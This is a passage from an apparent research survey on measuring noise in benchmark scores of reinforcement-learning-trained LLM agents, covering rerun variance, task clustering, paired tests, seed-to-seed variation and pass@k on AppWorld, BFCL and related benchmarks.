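Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the agent's success rate across tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between attempts at the same task. The ICC is 1 when each task gives the same result on every attempt, and 0 when all tasks have the same success rate and their results differ only by chance.

For pass-or-fail scores, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall success rate. The standard deviation between reruns on $n$ tasks is therefore about

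$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\mathrm{ICC})\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An agent that scores 70% on AppWorld's 168 test-normal tasks would vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.9 points if its intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, were 0.7, and 1.1 points if it were 0.9. Pu and colleagues estimate a standard error of half a point for CANOPY's average over four attempts, which implies about 1 point for a single attempt and an ICC near 0.9.

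Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in two benchmarks: GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The ICC depended on both the agent and the questions. GPT-5 with web search had an ICC of 0.77 on GAIA's easiest level and 0.50 on FRAMES, so the ICC on one benchmark is a poor guide to the ICC on another. The estimates settled only after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

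An agent with a higher ICC isn't always more consistent. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent, but their figures imply that its variance between attempts at the same question was roughly double GPT-4o's (0.094 versus 0.043). GPT-4o had little room to vary because it failed almost everything. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rate differed much more from question to question. The standard deviation between reruns is more useful than the ICC for judging a gain in points.

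### Which tasks the benchmark contains

Nobody trains an agent in order to complete AppWorld's 168 test-normal tasks. They stand in for the many similar tasks that the benchmark's creators could have written. Miller therefore treats a test set as a random sample from a much larger pool. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool. For one attempt at each of $n$ unrelated tasks, it is

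$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on 168 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/168}$, or 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 63% to 77%. This interval already includes the effect of sampling in a single run, so the variation between reruns does not need to be added.

However, AppWorld's tasks come in scenarios of three, and tasks from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If outcomes within groups of $m$ tasks have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

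$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With three tasks per scenario and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is $1+2\times0.5=2$. The 168 tasks then give as much information as 84 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5.0 points. The 95% interval becomes about 60% to 80%.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for AppWorld, if slightly cautious. GPT-5.5's 15 failed tasks were spread over ten scenarios, which is possible only if the correlation was between about 0.2 and 0.4. LOOP's TGC and SGC on test-normal similarly put its correlation between about 0.2 and 0.6. A team that has the individual results can compute the clustered standard error directly instead of assuming a correlation. Miller did this for three question-answering benchmarks and found clustered standard errors 1.1 to 3 times the ordinary ones.

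The table applies these formulas to test sets that teams have used, with a correlation of 0.5 where tasks are grouped. The scores are round numbers for illustration.

| Test set | Tasks | Score | Standard error, unrelated tasks | Standard error, grouped tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld dev | 57 | 50% | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| AppWorld test-normal | 168 | 70% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| AppWorld test-challenge | 417 | 50% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
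| BFCL, all multi-turn tasks | 800 | 40% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| BFCL, 100 conversations in four versions | 400 | 40% | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| BFCL, random split | 80 | 50% | 5.6 | slightly higher |
| BFCL, base tasks only | 75 | 50% | 5.8 | not grouped |

Zhong and colleagues tested RC-GRPO on the 80-task split. A score of 50% on that split has a 95% interval from 39% to 61%. The 75-task set comes from *Where to Start, How to Move* (2026), which used 100 other base tasks for training and 25 for validation.

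Counting reruns as extra tasks in these formulas is a mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues make it in their first formula for the standard error, which divides by the total number of attempts. With four attempts at each of 168 tasks and a score of 70%, that formula gives 1.8 points. If the ICC is 0.7, the correct figure is 3.1 points, even before allowing for scenarios. The variance formula later in their paper is correct.

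How much a score varies depends on whether the tasks stay the same. In one test session, the coding agent with 128 tasks made four attempts at each task, and about 20% of the 512 attempts succeeded. Between sessions on the same tasks, the overall score should vary by about 1.0 point. For a new set of 128 tasks, the same figures imply a standard error of about 3 points. Treating the 512 attempts as unrelated gives 1.75 points, which is too high for the same tasks and too low for new ones.

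### Choices in the test set-up

The effects of sampling and task selection shrink with more data, but a different prompt can shift the scores of all runs in the same direction. Liu and colleagues changed parts of BFCL's set-up while keeping the model's weights fixed, and averaged each score over three seeds.

The first comparison was between two ways of showing the model what has happened so far. The "native" template keeps each earlier message separate, in the model's own chat format, while the "context" template pastes the whole history into a single user message. Both contain the same information, but the native template scored 6 to 8 points higher with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added another 2 to 5 points for the Qwen3 models.

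The system prompt had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues wrote a version that tells the model to stop and summarize once the request is complete, to check each tool's required fields, to break up complex requests, and to read error messages and try again. These are Qwen3-4B's multi-turn scores, in percent:

| Qwen3-4B | BFCL multi-turn |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained, default prompt | 22.7 ± 0.9 |
| Untrained, stronger prompt | 37.2 ± 1.4 |
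| After RL | 39.4 ± 0.7 |

The stronger prompt alone raised the untrained model's score by 14.5 points. The trained model apparently used that prompt too, so RL added only 2.2 points. Comparing the trained model with the untrained model under the default prompt would have made RL seem to add 16.7 points.

Length alone doesn't explain the longer prompt's gain, since pasting in the default prompt twice gave 23.6%, while adding just the first two new instructions gave 36.0%. The new instructions may not explain the whole gain either. As printed, the longer prompt also specifies the JSON call format that Qwen3 models normally use, whereas the default prompt specifies a bracketed list of functions.

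Giving both models the same default prompt isn't a fair test, because training can teach an agent to retry after an error, which the stronger prompt also tells it to do. The untrained model should get a good prompt before anyone measures the gain from RL. But this result doesn't show that a better prompt could replace most of the training gains on BFCL. Liu and colleagues trained on other datasets, one step at a time, and an agent that practises on BFCL's own conversations can learn much more about them.

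Differences in set-up also make baselines from separate papers hard to compare. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks in this study and 33.5% in the *EnvFactory* experiments. On AppWorld, a larger interaction budget raised the same CANOPY checkpoint's score from 79.5% to 86.9%. The scaffold can affect scores even more. Devstral-2, a coding model in the SWE-bench study, scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other.

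### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent A completes 118 of AppWorld's 168 test-normal tasks (70.2%) and agent B completes 126 (75.0%). For now, ignore the scenarios. If the two agents had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

$$\sqrt{3.5^2+3.3^2}\approx4.9 \text{ points}$$

B's lead of 4.8 points is about one standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

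But both agents attempted the same tasks. If the test happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. A *paired test* accounts for this by comparing the two agents' results on each task. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

| | Agents that mostly agree | Agents that often disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both succeed | 116 tasks | 102 tasks |
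| Only B succeeds | 10 | 24 |
| Only A succeeds | 2 | 16 |
| Both fail | 40 | 26 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.04 | 0.27 |

Only tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails help to decide which is better. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. In the left column, 12 tosses would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly 158 times in 4,096, or about 4% of the time. In the right column, 40 tosses would split 24 to 16 or more unevenly 27% of the time. The same eight-task lead is therefore moderate evidence in the left column and very weak evidence in the right.

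This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which statisticians have used since 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) recommends a one-sided version for checking whether compressing a model has made it worse.

The test treats tasks as independent, so its result can be misleading when several tasks come from the same scenario. Suppose B's ten wins in the left column came from only four scenarios, with three tasks in each of the first three and one in the fourth, and A's two wins came from a fifth. There are then five independent comparisons, worth 3, 3, 3 and 1 tasks to B and 2 to A. If a coin toss decides which agent wins each scenario, one agent leads by at least eight tasks in 6 of the 32 possible outcomes, so the probability rises from 0.04 to 0.19.

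When two agents each attempt every task several times, a team comparing them should average each agent's scores on each task, take the difference between the two averages, and compute the standard error from those differences, grouped by scenario. Counting every attempt as a separate task would again exaggerate the evidence.

Someone who has only two published scores can't do any of this, but can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which is based on comparisons of many pairs of models. With one attempt per task, the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. By this rule, a lead on test-normal would have to be about 7 points to be convincing, or about 10 after allowing for scenarios.

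With Qwen2.5-7B, RC-GRPO solved nine more of the 80 tasks than ordinary GRPO. By McNemar's test, this difference would be significant at the usual 5% level if there were at most 17 tasks that one model solved and the other failed, but not if there were 19 or more. Zhong and colleagues' published totals don't show how many there were. With Llama-3.1-8B, RC-GRPO led by two tasks, which would not be significant however many tasks the models disagreed on.

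### What reruns can and cannot settle

If the only question is whether one agent would beat another again on the same tasks, reruns are enough to answer it. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs that each agent needs to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ points:

$$n_{\text{runs}} \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The two $z$ values add up to 2.8 for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% chance of a false alarm.

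Smaller benchmarks need more runs, because each task counts for more of the score. The table scales the SWE-bench study's median of 1.5 points up to 2.6 points for 168 AppWorld tasks, assuming that an agent's results vary as much between runs on each AppWorld task as on each SWE-bench task.

| True difference | Runs per agent, 500 tasks | Runs per agent, 168 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 36 | 106 |
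| 2 points | 9 | 27 |
| 5 points | 2 | 5 |
| 10 points | 1 | 2 |

An agent whose scores vary less needs far fewer runs. If CANOPY's scores really vary by only about 1 point between attempts, four runs of each version would be enough to detect a 2-point difference on test-normal.

Ranking agents on three runs each, a common choice, can easily put them in the wrong order. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents built on the same models. The weaker agent ranked higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws of three runs per agent. Detecting the widest gaps reliably would have taken about 20 to 66 runs per agent.

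If the question is which agent would do better on new tasks, reruns help only up to a point. Miller's formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect shows why:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

Each agent makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the agents' variances between attempts at the same task. They are divided by $K$, so more attempts reduce their contribution. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task, which more attempts do not reduce.

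Suppose two agents attempt the same 168 tasks, each agent's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the tasks, and the two agents' rates have a correlation of 0.5. With one attempt per task, the smallest detectable difference between their average scores is 14 points. It falls to 8.8 points with four attempts and 7.4 with ten, but can't go below 6.2 with any number of attempts. Grouping the tasks by scenario would raise all these figures.

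The limit is much lower for similar agents. If the correlation is 0.9, as it might be for two checkpoints trained from the same base model, unlimited attempts would lower the detectable difference to 2.8 points. Wang finds that for pairs of models, sampling usually contributes more to the uncertainty than the choice of tasks, so averaging over reruns helps. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is almost the same size as test-normal. Wang estimates that a difference on HumanEval must reach 11 points to be significant in a typical unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one averaged over many attempts.

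With a fixed number of attempts, it is better to attempt every task once before repeating any. One attempt at all 168 tasks gives a more precise score than three attempts at 56 of them. The model's random sampling adds the same uncertainty in both cases, but the score on 168 tasks depends less on which tasks the test contains.

A smooth training curve can give false confidence because every point on it comes from the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit one recipe, that recipe will stay ahead throughout. Repeating the evaluation, no matter how many times, also can't correct an unfair prompt or show how training with another seed would have turned out.

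Large gaps between systems are much easier to establish than differences of two or three points between training recipes. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed the results of 18 AppWorld leaderboard systems on all 585 test tasks. A sample of 15% of the tasks (88) was enough to rank most pairs of systems in the same order as the full test, with about a fifth of comparisons left undecided. But most of the gaps were large, with the systems more than 5 points apart in 128 of the 153 pairs and more than 10 points apart in 108.

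## How much results vary between training runs and base models

Most papers about training agents on AppWorld or BFCL make a claim about a training recipe, for example that a change to GRPO produces better agents. Testing such a claim requires repeating the training from the start, because rerunning the evaluation on the same trained model doesn't show how much chance during training affected its score.

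### What a training seed changes

In RL, the random seed affects the training data because the policy generates it, whereas supervised fine-tuning runs with different seeds learn from the same examples. Suppose the policy solves a hard AppWorld task 5% of the time. In one run, it succeeds in the first update, and training reinforces that success. In another run with the same recipe, the first success comes ten updates later. From then on, the two policies produce different rollouts on every task, and nothing in the recipe makes them similar again.

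In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more datasets to fix the problem. They then found that variation between seeds had misled them. When they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. The model always chose the most probable token at test time, so random sampling in the test can't explain the spread.

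The low-scoring run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. But all three models were equally consistent at reasoning in Greek, so the seed can affect some measures much more than others. These models learned by imitation and used no tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller on AppWorld.

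A confidence interval can leave out variation between training runs. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used RL to teach Qwen3.5-4B to keep notes in files during long tasks. Their agent averaged 54.4% on 512 test tasks, compared with 48.0% for the strongest competing method. The 95% interval for the difference was 3.3 to 9.5 points. They computed it by resampling the test tasks, so it is good evidence that one trained agent is better than the other, but it doesn't cover how much the results would change if either method were trained with another seed.

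### Repeated runs on AppWorld

Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with seven RL methods, running each method three times per size. Their own method, ProCredit, rewards each step for the tests it newly passes. The table shows test-normal TGC for four of the methods, with the standard deviation between training runs.

| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
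| RLOO | 65.9 ± 3.8 | 72.7 ± 3.1 | 78.5 ± 0.8 |
| DAPO | 67.5 ± 5.6 | 77.0 ± 4.5 | 77.9 ± 1.2 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

DAPO's standard deviation of 5.6 points is consistent with three runs that scored about 62%, 67.5% and 73%. Sampling at test time explains little of this spread. The printed scores match averages over eight attempts at each test-normal task, and averaging would reduce the variation from sampling to about 0.7 points if the agent's intraclass correlation (ICC) were 0.7.

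The spread also depends on the measure and the test set. The 4B model's SGC after GRPO was 42.3 ± 3.2, a much larger spread than for TGC, partly because one failed task fails the whole scenario. The 35B model's TGC after GRPO was 66.7 ± 3.7 on test-challenge, although the same three runs differed by only 0.6 points on test-normal.

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If results follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.3 points from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 8 points. ProCredit's standard deviation of 0.5 points at 4B is therefore weak evidence that the method is unusually stable. At 9B, its runs varied more than GRPO's. Pooling all 21 standard deviations for test-normal gives a steadier estimate of about 2.9 points.

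Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on AppWorld eight times with the same settings and different seeds. They averaged each run's scores over the last fifth of training, which removes most of the noise from single tests. The eight runs averaged 77.0% on test-normal and 56.8% on test-challenge.

Xu and colleagues don't give a standard deviation for AppWorld, but they report test scores for the runs that did best and worst on the development tasks. The best run scored 78.5% on test-normal and 68.4% on test-challenge, while the worst scored 65.1% and 42.1%. Whatever the other six runs scored, the standard deviation must have been at least 4.8 points on test-normal and 7.1 on test-challenge.

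One weak run accounts for much of the spread on test-normal, since the other seven averaged 78.7%. In the Greek study, too, one run was much worse than the other two, which were similar. If such failures are occasional, a few runs can easily include none. Three runs drawn at random from these eight would exclude the weak one five times in eight.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose two methods have $n$ training runs each and both vary with a standard deviation of $s$. In a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, the difference between their averages is significant if it exceeds

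$$t_{2n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $t_{2n-2}$ is a constant that shrinks as the number of runs grows. With three runs per method it is 2.78, so the difference must exceed about 2.27 standard deviations. That is 6.8 points if $s$ is 3, and 2.9 points if $s$ is 1.3.

| Runs per method | $s$ = 1.3 points | $s$ = 3 points | $s$ = 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 21.5 |
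| 3 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

A method whose true advantage is exactly at the threshold would pass only about half the time, so detecting that advantage reliably takes more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with their standard deviation of 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs per configuration. A 3.2-point difference would take about 40, and both numbers were more than they had the resources to do.

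ProCredit's lead over GRPO is fairly reliable. When the test uses the spread of both methods' runs, the lead passes in four of six comparisons (three model sizes on two test sets). Ma and colleagues emphasize a less reliable result, ProCredit's 4.1-point lead at 4B over DAPO, the strongest method that uses only the final outcome. DAPO's runs varied so much that this lead would have to be about 9 points to pass.

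None of ProCredit's six leads over the strongest outcome-only method is significant. Comparing against the strongest method is a somewhat harsh test, because the best of four noisy averages is likely to be inflated by chance.

The most informative comparison is with GRPO plus final progress, which differs from ProCredit only in not crediting individual steps. Only one of the six differences passes on its own, but all six favour ProCredit. Averaged over the three model sizes, ProCredit's lead on test-normal is 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. Crediting individual steps therefore quite likely helps.

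Estimates from three runs can make a difference look more or less reliable than it is. At 35B, RLOO beat GRPO by 3.5 points on test-normal, and the difference easily passed the test because both methods' scores happened to vary little between runs. On test-challenge, the same RLOO models scored 3.6 points lower than the GRPO models. In the 9B model, discounting later rewards lowered the score by 10 points, but this difference narrowly failed the test because the discounted runs varied by 5.7 points.

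### Gains from unrepeated runs

When a paper reports only one run per method, readers can't measure the variation between runs and have to use an estimate from another study. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, two single runs must differ by more than $1.96\times3\times\sqrt2$, or 8.3 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 3.6 points if the standard deviation is 1.3.

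*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain well below both thresholds. On AppWorld with Qwen2.5-14B, its method, G2PO, reached 27.6%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. G2PO treats identical observations from different rollouts as the same state, estimates that state's value from how those rollouts ended, and credits each step with the change in value.

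Their AppWorld table doesn't report the spread or the number of runs. Most of its scores match whole numbers of successes on 105 tasks. If the scores do come from 105 tasks, the 2.8-point lead is only three tasks. Even if both scores were averages over three runs, the lead would fall just short of the threshold for a standard deviation of 1.3.

The same paper has much stronger evidence from two other environments, where Wang and colleagues averaged over three seeds. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, G2PO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 72.8 ± 3.6 to 95.0 ± 0.8. This is a gain of 22.2 points, and about 6 would have been enough to distinguish it from variation between seeds. On WebShop, the score rose from 56.8 ± 3.8 to 71.2 ± 2.6, which is also more than seed variation would likely produce.

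G2PO reduces noise by averaging over steps with the same observation. On AppWorld, only about two steps share an observation on average, compared with about five in the other two environments. This could explain a smaller effect on AppWorld.

Ding and colleagues compared their method, SGCD, with GRPO in single AppWorld runs and explicitly did not claim that the difference was significant. SGCD scored 45.6% on test-normal and GRPO scored 42.9%, a lead of only four or five of the 168 tasks. GRPO's score corresponds to 72 tasks, but SGCD's does not correspond to a whole number, since 76 tasks would be 45.2% and 77 would be 45.8%, so it must be some kind of average or contain an error.

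On the airline tasks, Ding and colleagues' three SGCD training runs averaged 61.5 ± 0.6%, and their single GRPO run scored 58.3%. This 3.2-point lead would just pass the test if GRPO's scores varied as little between runs as SGCD's, but one run isn't enough to measure that variation.

Each CANOPY ablation was run only once, so which effects are convincing depends on the standard deviation borrowed from other experiments. If it is 3 points, only splitting each batch (17.4 points) and using eight rollouts per task (16.4) have convincing effects. The effects of the KL penalty (7.0), the hardest tasks (6.0) and the way the loss counts long rollouts (5.4) could be chance. If the standard deviation is 1.3 points, all five effects are convincing, and only the 1.8-point effect of the dense reward remains in doubt.

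### Linked runs and poor settings

Xu and colleagues tried to use the variation between runs through *population-based training*, in which several copies of a model train in parallel and their scores on validation tasks are compared regularly. A copy that is far behind gets the weights and some of the settings of a stronger one, and then some settings are changed at random. A copy that is slightly behind keeps its weights, and only its settings change. The comparison below has eight independent runs and eight runs linked in this way, all of Qwen3.5-4B on AppWorld, with the same computing budget for each group.

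| | Independent | Linked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test-normal, mean of eight | 77.0 | 84.7 |
| Test-normal, best run on development tasks | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| Test-normal, worst run on development tasks | 65.1 | 80.4 |
| Test-challenge, mean of eight | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| Test-challenge, best run on development tasks | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Test-challenge, worst run on development tasks | 42.1 | 67.2 |

The linked runs copy one another, so their eight scores are closer to one result than to eight independent ones. A proper repetition requires training a new population. Xu and colleagues trained two populations on Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following problems. The populations averaged 60.6% and 59.8%, compared with 49.3% for independent runs. On AppWorld, they trained a second population that couldn't change the test-time settings, and it averaged 82.8% on test-normal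 and 60.3% on test-challenge. These results make the linked runs' higher average fairly credible.

A team that wants just one model would probably pick the run with the best development score. Of the two runs chosen this way, the one with linking scored higher on familiar apps (86.9% against 78.5%) but lower on the set with unfamiliar apps (64.2% against 68.4%). With only two models compared, the effect of linking on unfamiliar apps remains uncertain.

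The choice of settings can matter far more than the seed. On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, independent runs with carefully tuned settings averaged 75.4%. Xu and colleagues then tried settings that they considered plausible before tuning, with double the learning rate, four passes through each batch instead of two, half as many rollouts per task, larger allowed changes to the policy and smaller minibatches. With these settings, the independent runs improved at first and then declined to an average of 40.9%. The linked runs still reached 76.4% because they could change the settings during training.

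Training a badly tuned baseline with more seeds does not make a comparison fair. Ma and colleagues ran each competing method with the settings from its original paper, and most of those papers used other training tasks. One of the methods, GiGPO, scored 57.0% with the 35B model on test-normal. Its default setting discounts later rewards by 5% per step. Without the discount it reached 74.4%, a difference that running three seeds per method at the original settings would not have exposed.

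### The best run and the best checkpoint

When training runs differ only by chance, the best one will score above their average. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three runs and 1.42 for the best of eight. With a standard deviation of 3 points, reporting only the best run therefore adds about 2.5 points on average with three runs and 4.3 with eight. LOOP's published 71.3% came from its best run, which scored 4.9 points above the average of its three runs.

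Some of a lucky run's advantage is real. If the seed led to better weights, the model will stay ahead when retested, and the team has good reason to release it. But its score overstates what another team should expect from the same training recipe. A fair comparison of methods needs the average of all runs, or at least the same number of runs for each method.

One checkpoint can outscore the others by chance alone. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints once each on test-normal, and scores vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The highest score will typically be about 3.5 points above the average, but on average that lead will disappear when the checkpoint is tested again.

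Choosing a run by its score on development tasks avoids this bias, but AppWorld's development tasks are a weak guide to which good run is best. Among the eight independent runs of Xu and colleagues, the one with the highest development score reached 78.5% on test-normal. The others, leaving out the weak run, averaged 78.7%, so choosing by development score did not improve the result. In another group of eight, which started from varied settings and trained independently, the run with the highest development score reached 72.8%, below the group's average of 75.6%. Among the linked runs, the run with the lowest development score did better on test-challenge than the run with the highest.

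The 55 development tasks are probably too few to represent the test sets, and most of them come in groups of three from the same scenario. More evaluation reruns probably wouldn't have helped, because each development score was already an average over many evaluations during the last fifth of training. The development scores were still enough to identify the weak independent run, so they are more useful for rejecting a bad run than for choosing among good ones.

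Leaving out failed runs creates a similar bias. Dropping the weak run from the eight would raise the average from 77.0% to 78.7% on test-normal and from 56.8% to 58.9% on test-challenge, and would make the recipe look much more stable. A paper should therefore state how many runs the team started as well as how many it averaged.

### The same model in three papers

Three teams trained Qwen3.5-4B on AppWorld's 90 training tasks and tested it on the same two test sets. Their baseline scores, measured without each team's new method, differ from one another by far more than any team's method raised its score.

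| | Ding and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline algorithm | GRPO | GRPO | GSPO |
| Training runs | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Test-normal TGC | 42.9 | 66.3 | 77.0 |
| Test-challenge TGC | 24.7 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| Rollouts per round of training | 64 | 200 | up to 384 |
| Step limit in training | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Token limit for a rollout | 16,384 after the prompt | 28,672 to 32,768 after the prompt | 65,536 including the prompt |
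| Reward | full success | full success | share of tests passed |

The step and token limits given for Ma and colleagues are the ones they list for ProCredit. The 23-point gap between the two GRPO baselines is too large for ordinary variation between seeds. A harder test set-up can't easily explain it either, because the untrained model scored higher in Ding and colleagues' experiments (23.8%) than in Ma and colleagues' (17.8%). Training raised the score by 19 points for Ding and colleagues and by 49 for Ma and colleagues.

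The token limit is a likely cause. Ding and colleagues' set-up gives an agent that uses all 30 steps about 550 tokens per step, and Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning before it acts. The step limit may also have hurt. After ProCredit training, the 4B agent took an average of 34 steps on the hardest third of the difficulty range. But Xu and colleagues got the highest score with a limit of 30 steps in training and 50 in testing, so a training limit of 30 doesn't by itself prevent good training.

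The amount of training also differed. Xu and colleagues trained each run for 66 hours on four GPUs, or roughly 40,000 rollouts judging by the time between checkpoints, while Ma and colleagues used 10,000. Xu and colleagues had also tuned their settings in earlier trial runs. Ding and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.04, which is 400 times as strong as CANOPY's and may have kept the policy close to the untrained model. None of the teams changed these settings one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

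Even if SGCD's small improvement were real, it would be over a recipe that scores more than 20 points below another team's ordinary GRPO. If SGCD works by compensating for a short token limit or a lack of training, it may add nothing once those problems are fixed.

Supervised fine-tuning severely damaged the model in Ding and colleagues' experiment. But when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on rollouts generated in AppWorld, its test-normal score rose slightly, from 17.8% to 19.9%. The damage must therefore have come from the examples or the procedure.

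### Which findings hold for other base models

Almost all RL results on AppWorld come from Alibaba's Qwen models, so how they would transfer to other developers' models is largely unknown. On BFCL, a few teams have also trained versions of Meta's Llama. The table lists the main comparisons teams have made on more than one model, counting each Qwen generation as a separate model.

| Comparison | Result on one model or family | Result on another |
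| --- | --- | --- |
| SEAL against GRPO, BFCL | Better on two sizes of Qwen2.5 | Better on a Llama-based model |
| SeeUPO against GRPO, AppWorld and BFCL | Better on Qwen2.5-14B | Better on Qwen3-14B |
| RC-GRPO against GRPO, BFCL | Nine tasks better on Qwen2.5-7B | Two tasks better on Llama-3.1-8B |
| RLOO against LOOP, AppWorld | 13 and 11 points better on two sizes of Qwen3 | 3 points worse on Qwen2.5-32B |
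| PPO against GRPO, AppWorld | 5 points better on Qwen2.5-14B | 5 points worse on Qwen3-14B |
| SFT before GRPO, BFCL | Prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Did not prevent it on Qwen3-1.7B |

SEAL's advantage over GRPO has the broadest support because it appeared with base models from two developers, although each score comes from a single run. SeeUPO's advantage appeared with two generations of Qwen. RC-GRPO led by only two tasks on Llama, which is too small a margin to confirm its result on Qwen.

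RLOO led LOOP by 11 points on Qwen3 but trailed it by 3 on Qwen2.5-32B, and this change is probably not due to chance. Petrenko and colleagues averaged three runs in each case, so if the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the 14-point change is about four standard errors. The 3-point deficit alone is not significant. The results therefore show that RLOO's advantage on Qwen3 does not carry over to Qwen2.5-32B, but not that LOOP is better there.

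The reversal between PPO and GRPO is much weaker evidence that the base model matters. Hu, Fu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and a 5-point difference is just three of the 57 development tasks. The ranking also reversed between papers that used the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B. PPO beat GRPO by 5 points in the SeeUPO experiments, but GRPO beat PPO by 6 points in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Differences in set-up or seed can evidently produce a reversal that looks like an effect of the base model.

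Testing several sizes from one family is a weaker check, because the models probably share much of their training data and their chat format. It can still show whether an effect grows or shrinks with model size. ProCredit's lead over the strongest outcome-only method on test-normal was 4.1 points at 4B, 1.2 at 9B and 0.2 at 35B. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models produce fewer failed attempts, so partial credit helps less.

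The harm from discounting later rewards grew with model size, from 3 points at 4B to 10 at 9B and 13.5 at 35B. With three runs per version, the 4B result alone would not have been statistically significant, so a team that tested only that model could have missed how badly the setting hurts the 35B model.

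## What has changed in the agent when its score rises

When training raises an agent's score by much more than a rerun or a new seed could, the agent may be solving tasks that the base model couldn't, or it may be more reliable on tasks that the base model solved occasionally. It may also recover better from mistakes, which helps only if it has steps left. If it has mainly learned the habits that one benchmark rewards, the gain will shrink on other tasks.

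### New ability or better reliability

Researchers try to separate new ability from better reliability with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. They sample $n$ attempts, count the successes $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all failures.

If the base model solves a task 10% of the time and the trained model 60%, the trained model is far ahead on one attempt, but with 64 attempts both almost always succeed at least once. If the base model never solves the task, its pass@$k$ (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) stays at zero and the gap remains. So if the two models' scores meet as $k$ grows, training only made the agent more reliable. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that the scores met on mathematics problems, and argued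 that RL mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce.

An agent might be different, because it can use the result of one step to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer questions using a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions that need two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With one attempt, the base model scored 36.3% and the trained model 33.5%. The trained model moved ahead at about four attempts, and with 64 attempts it solved 81 questions and the base model 77.

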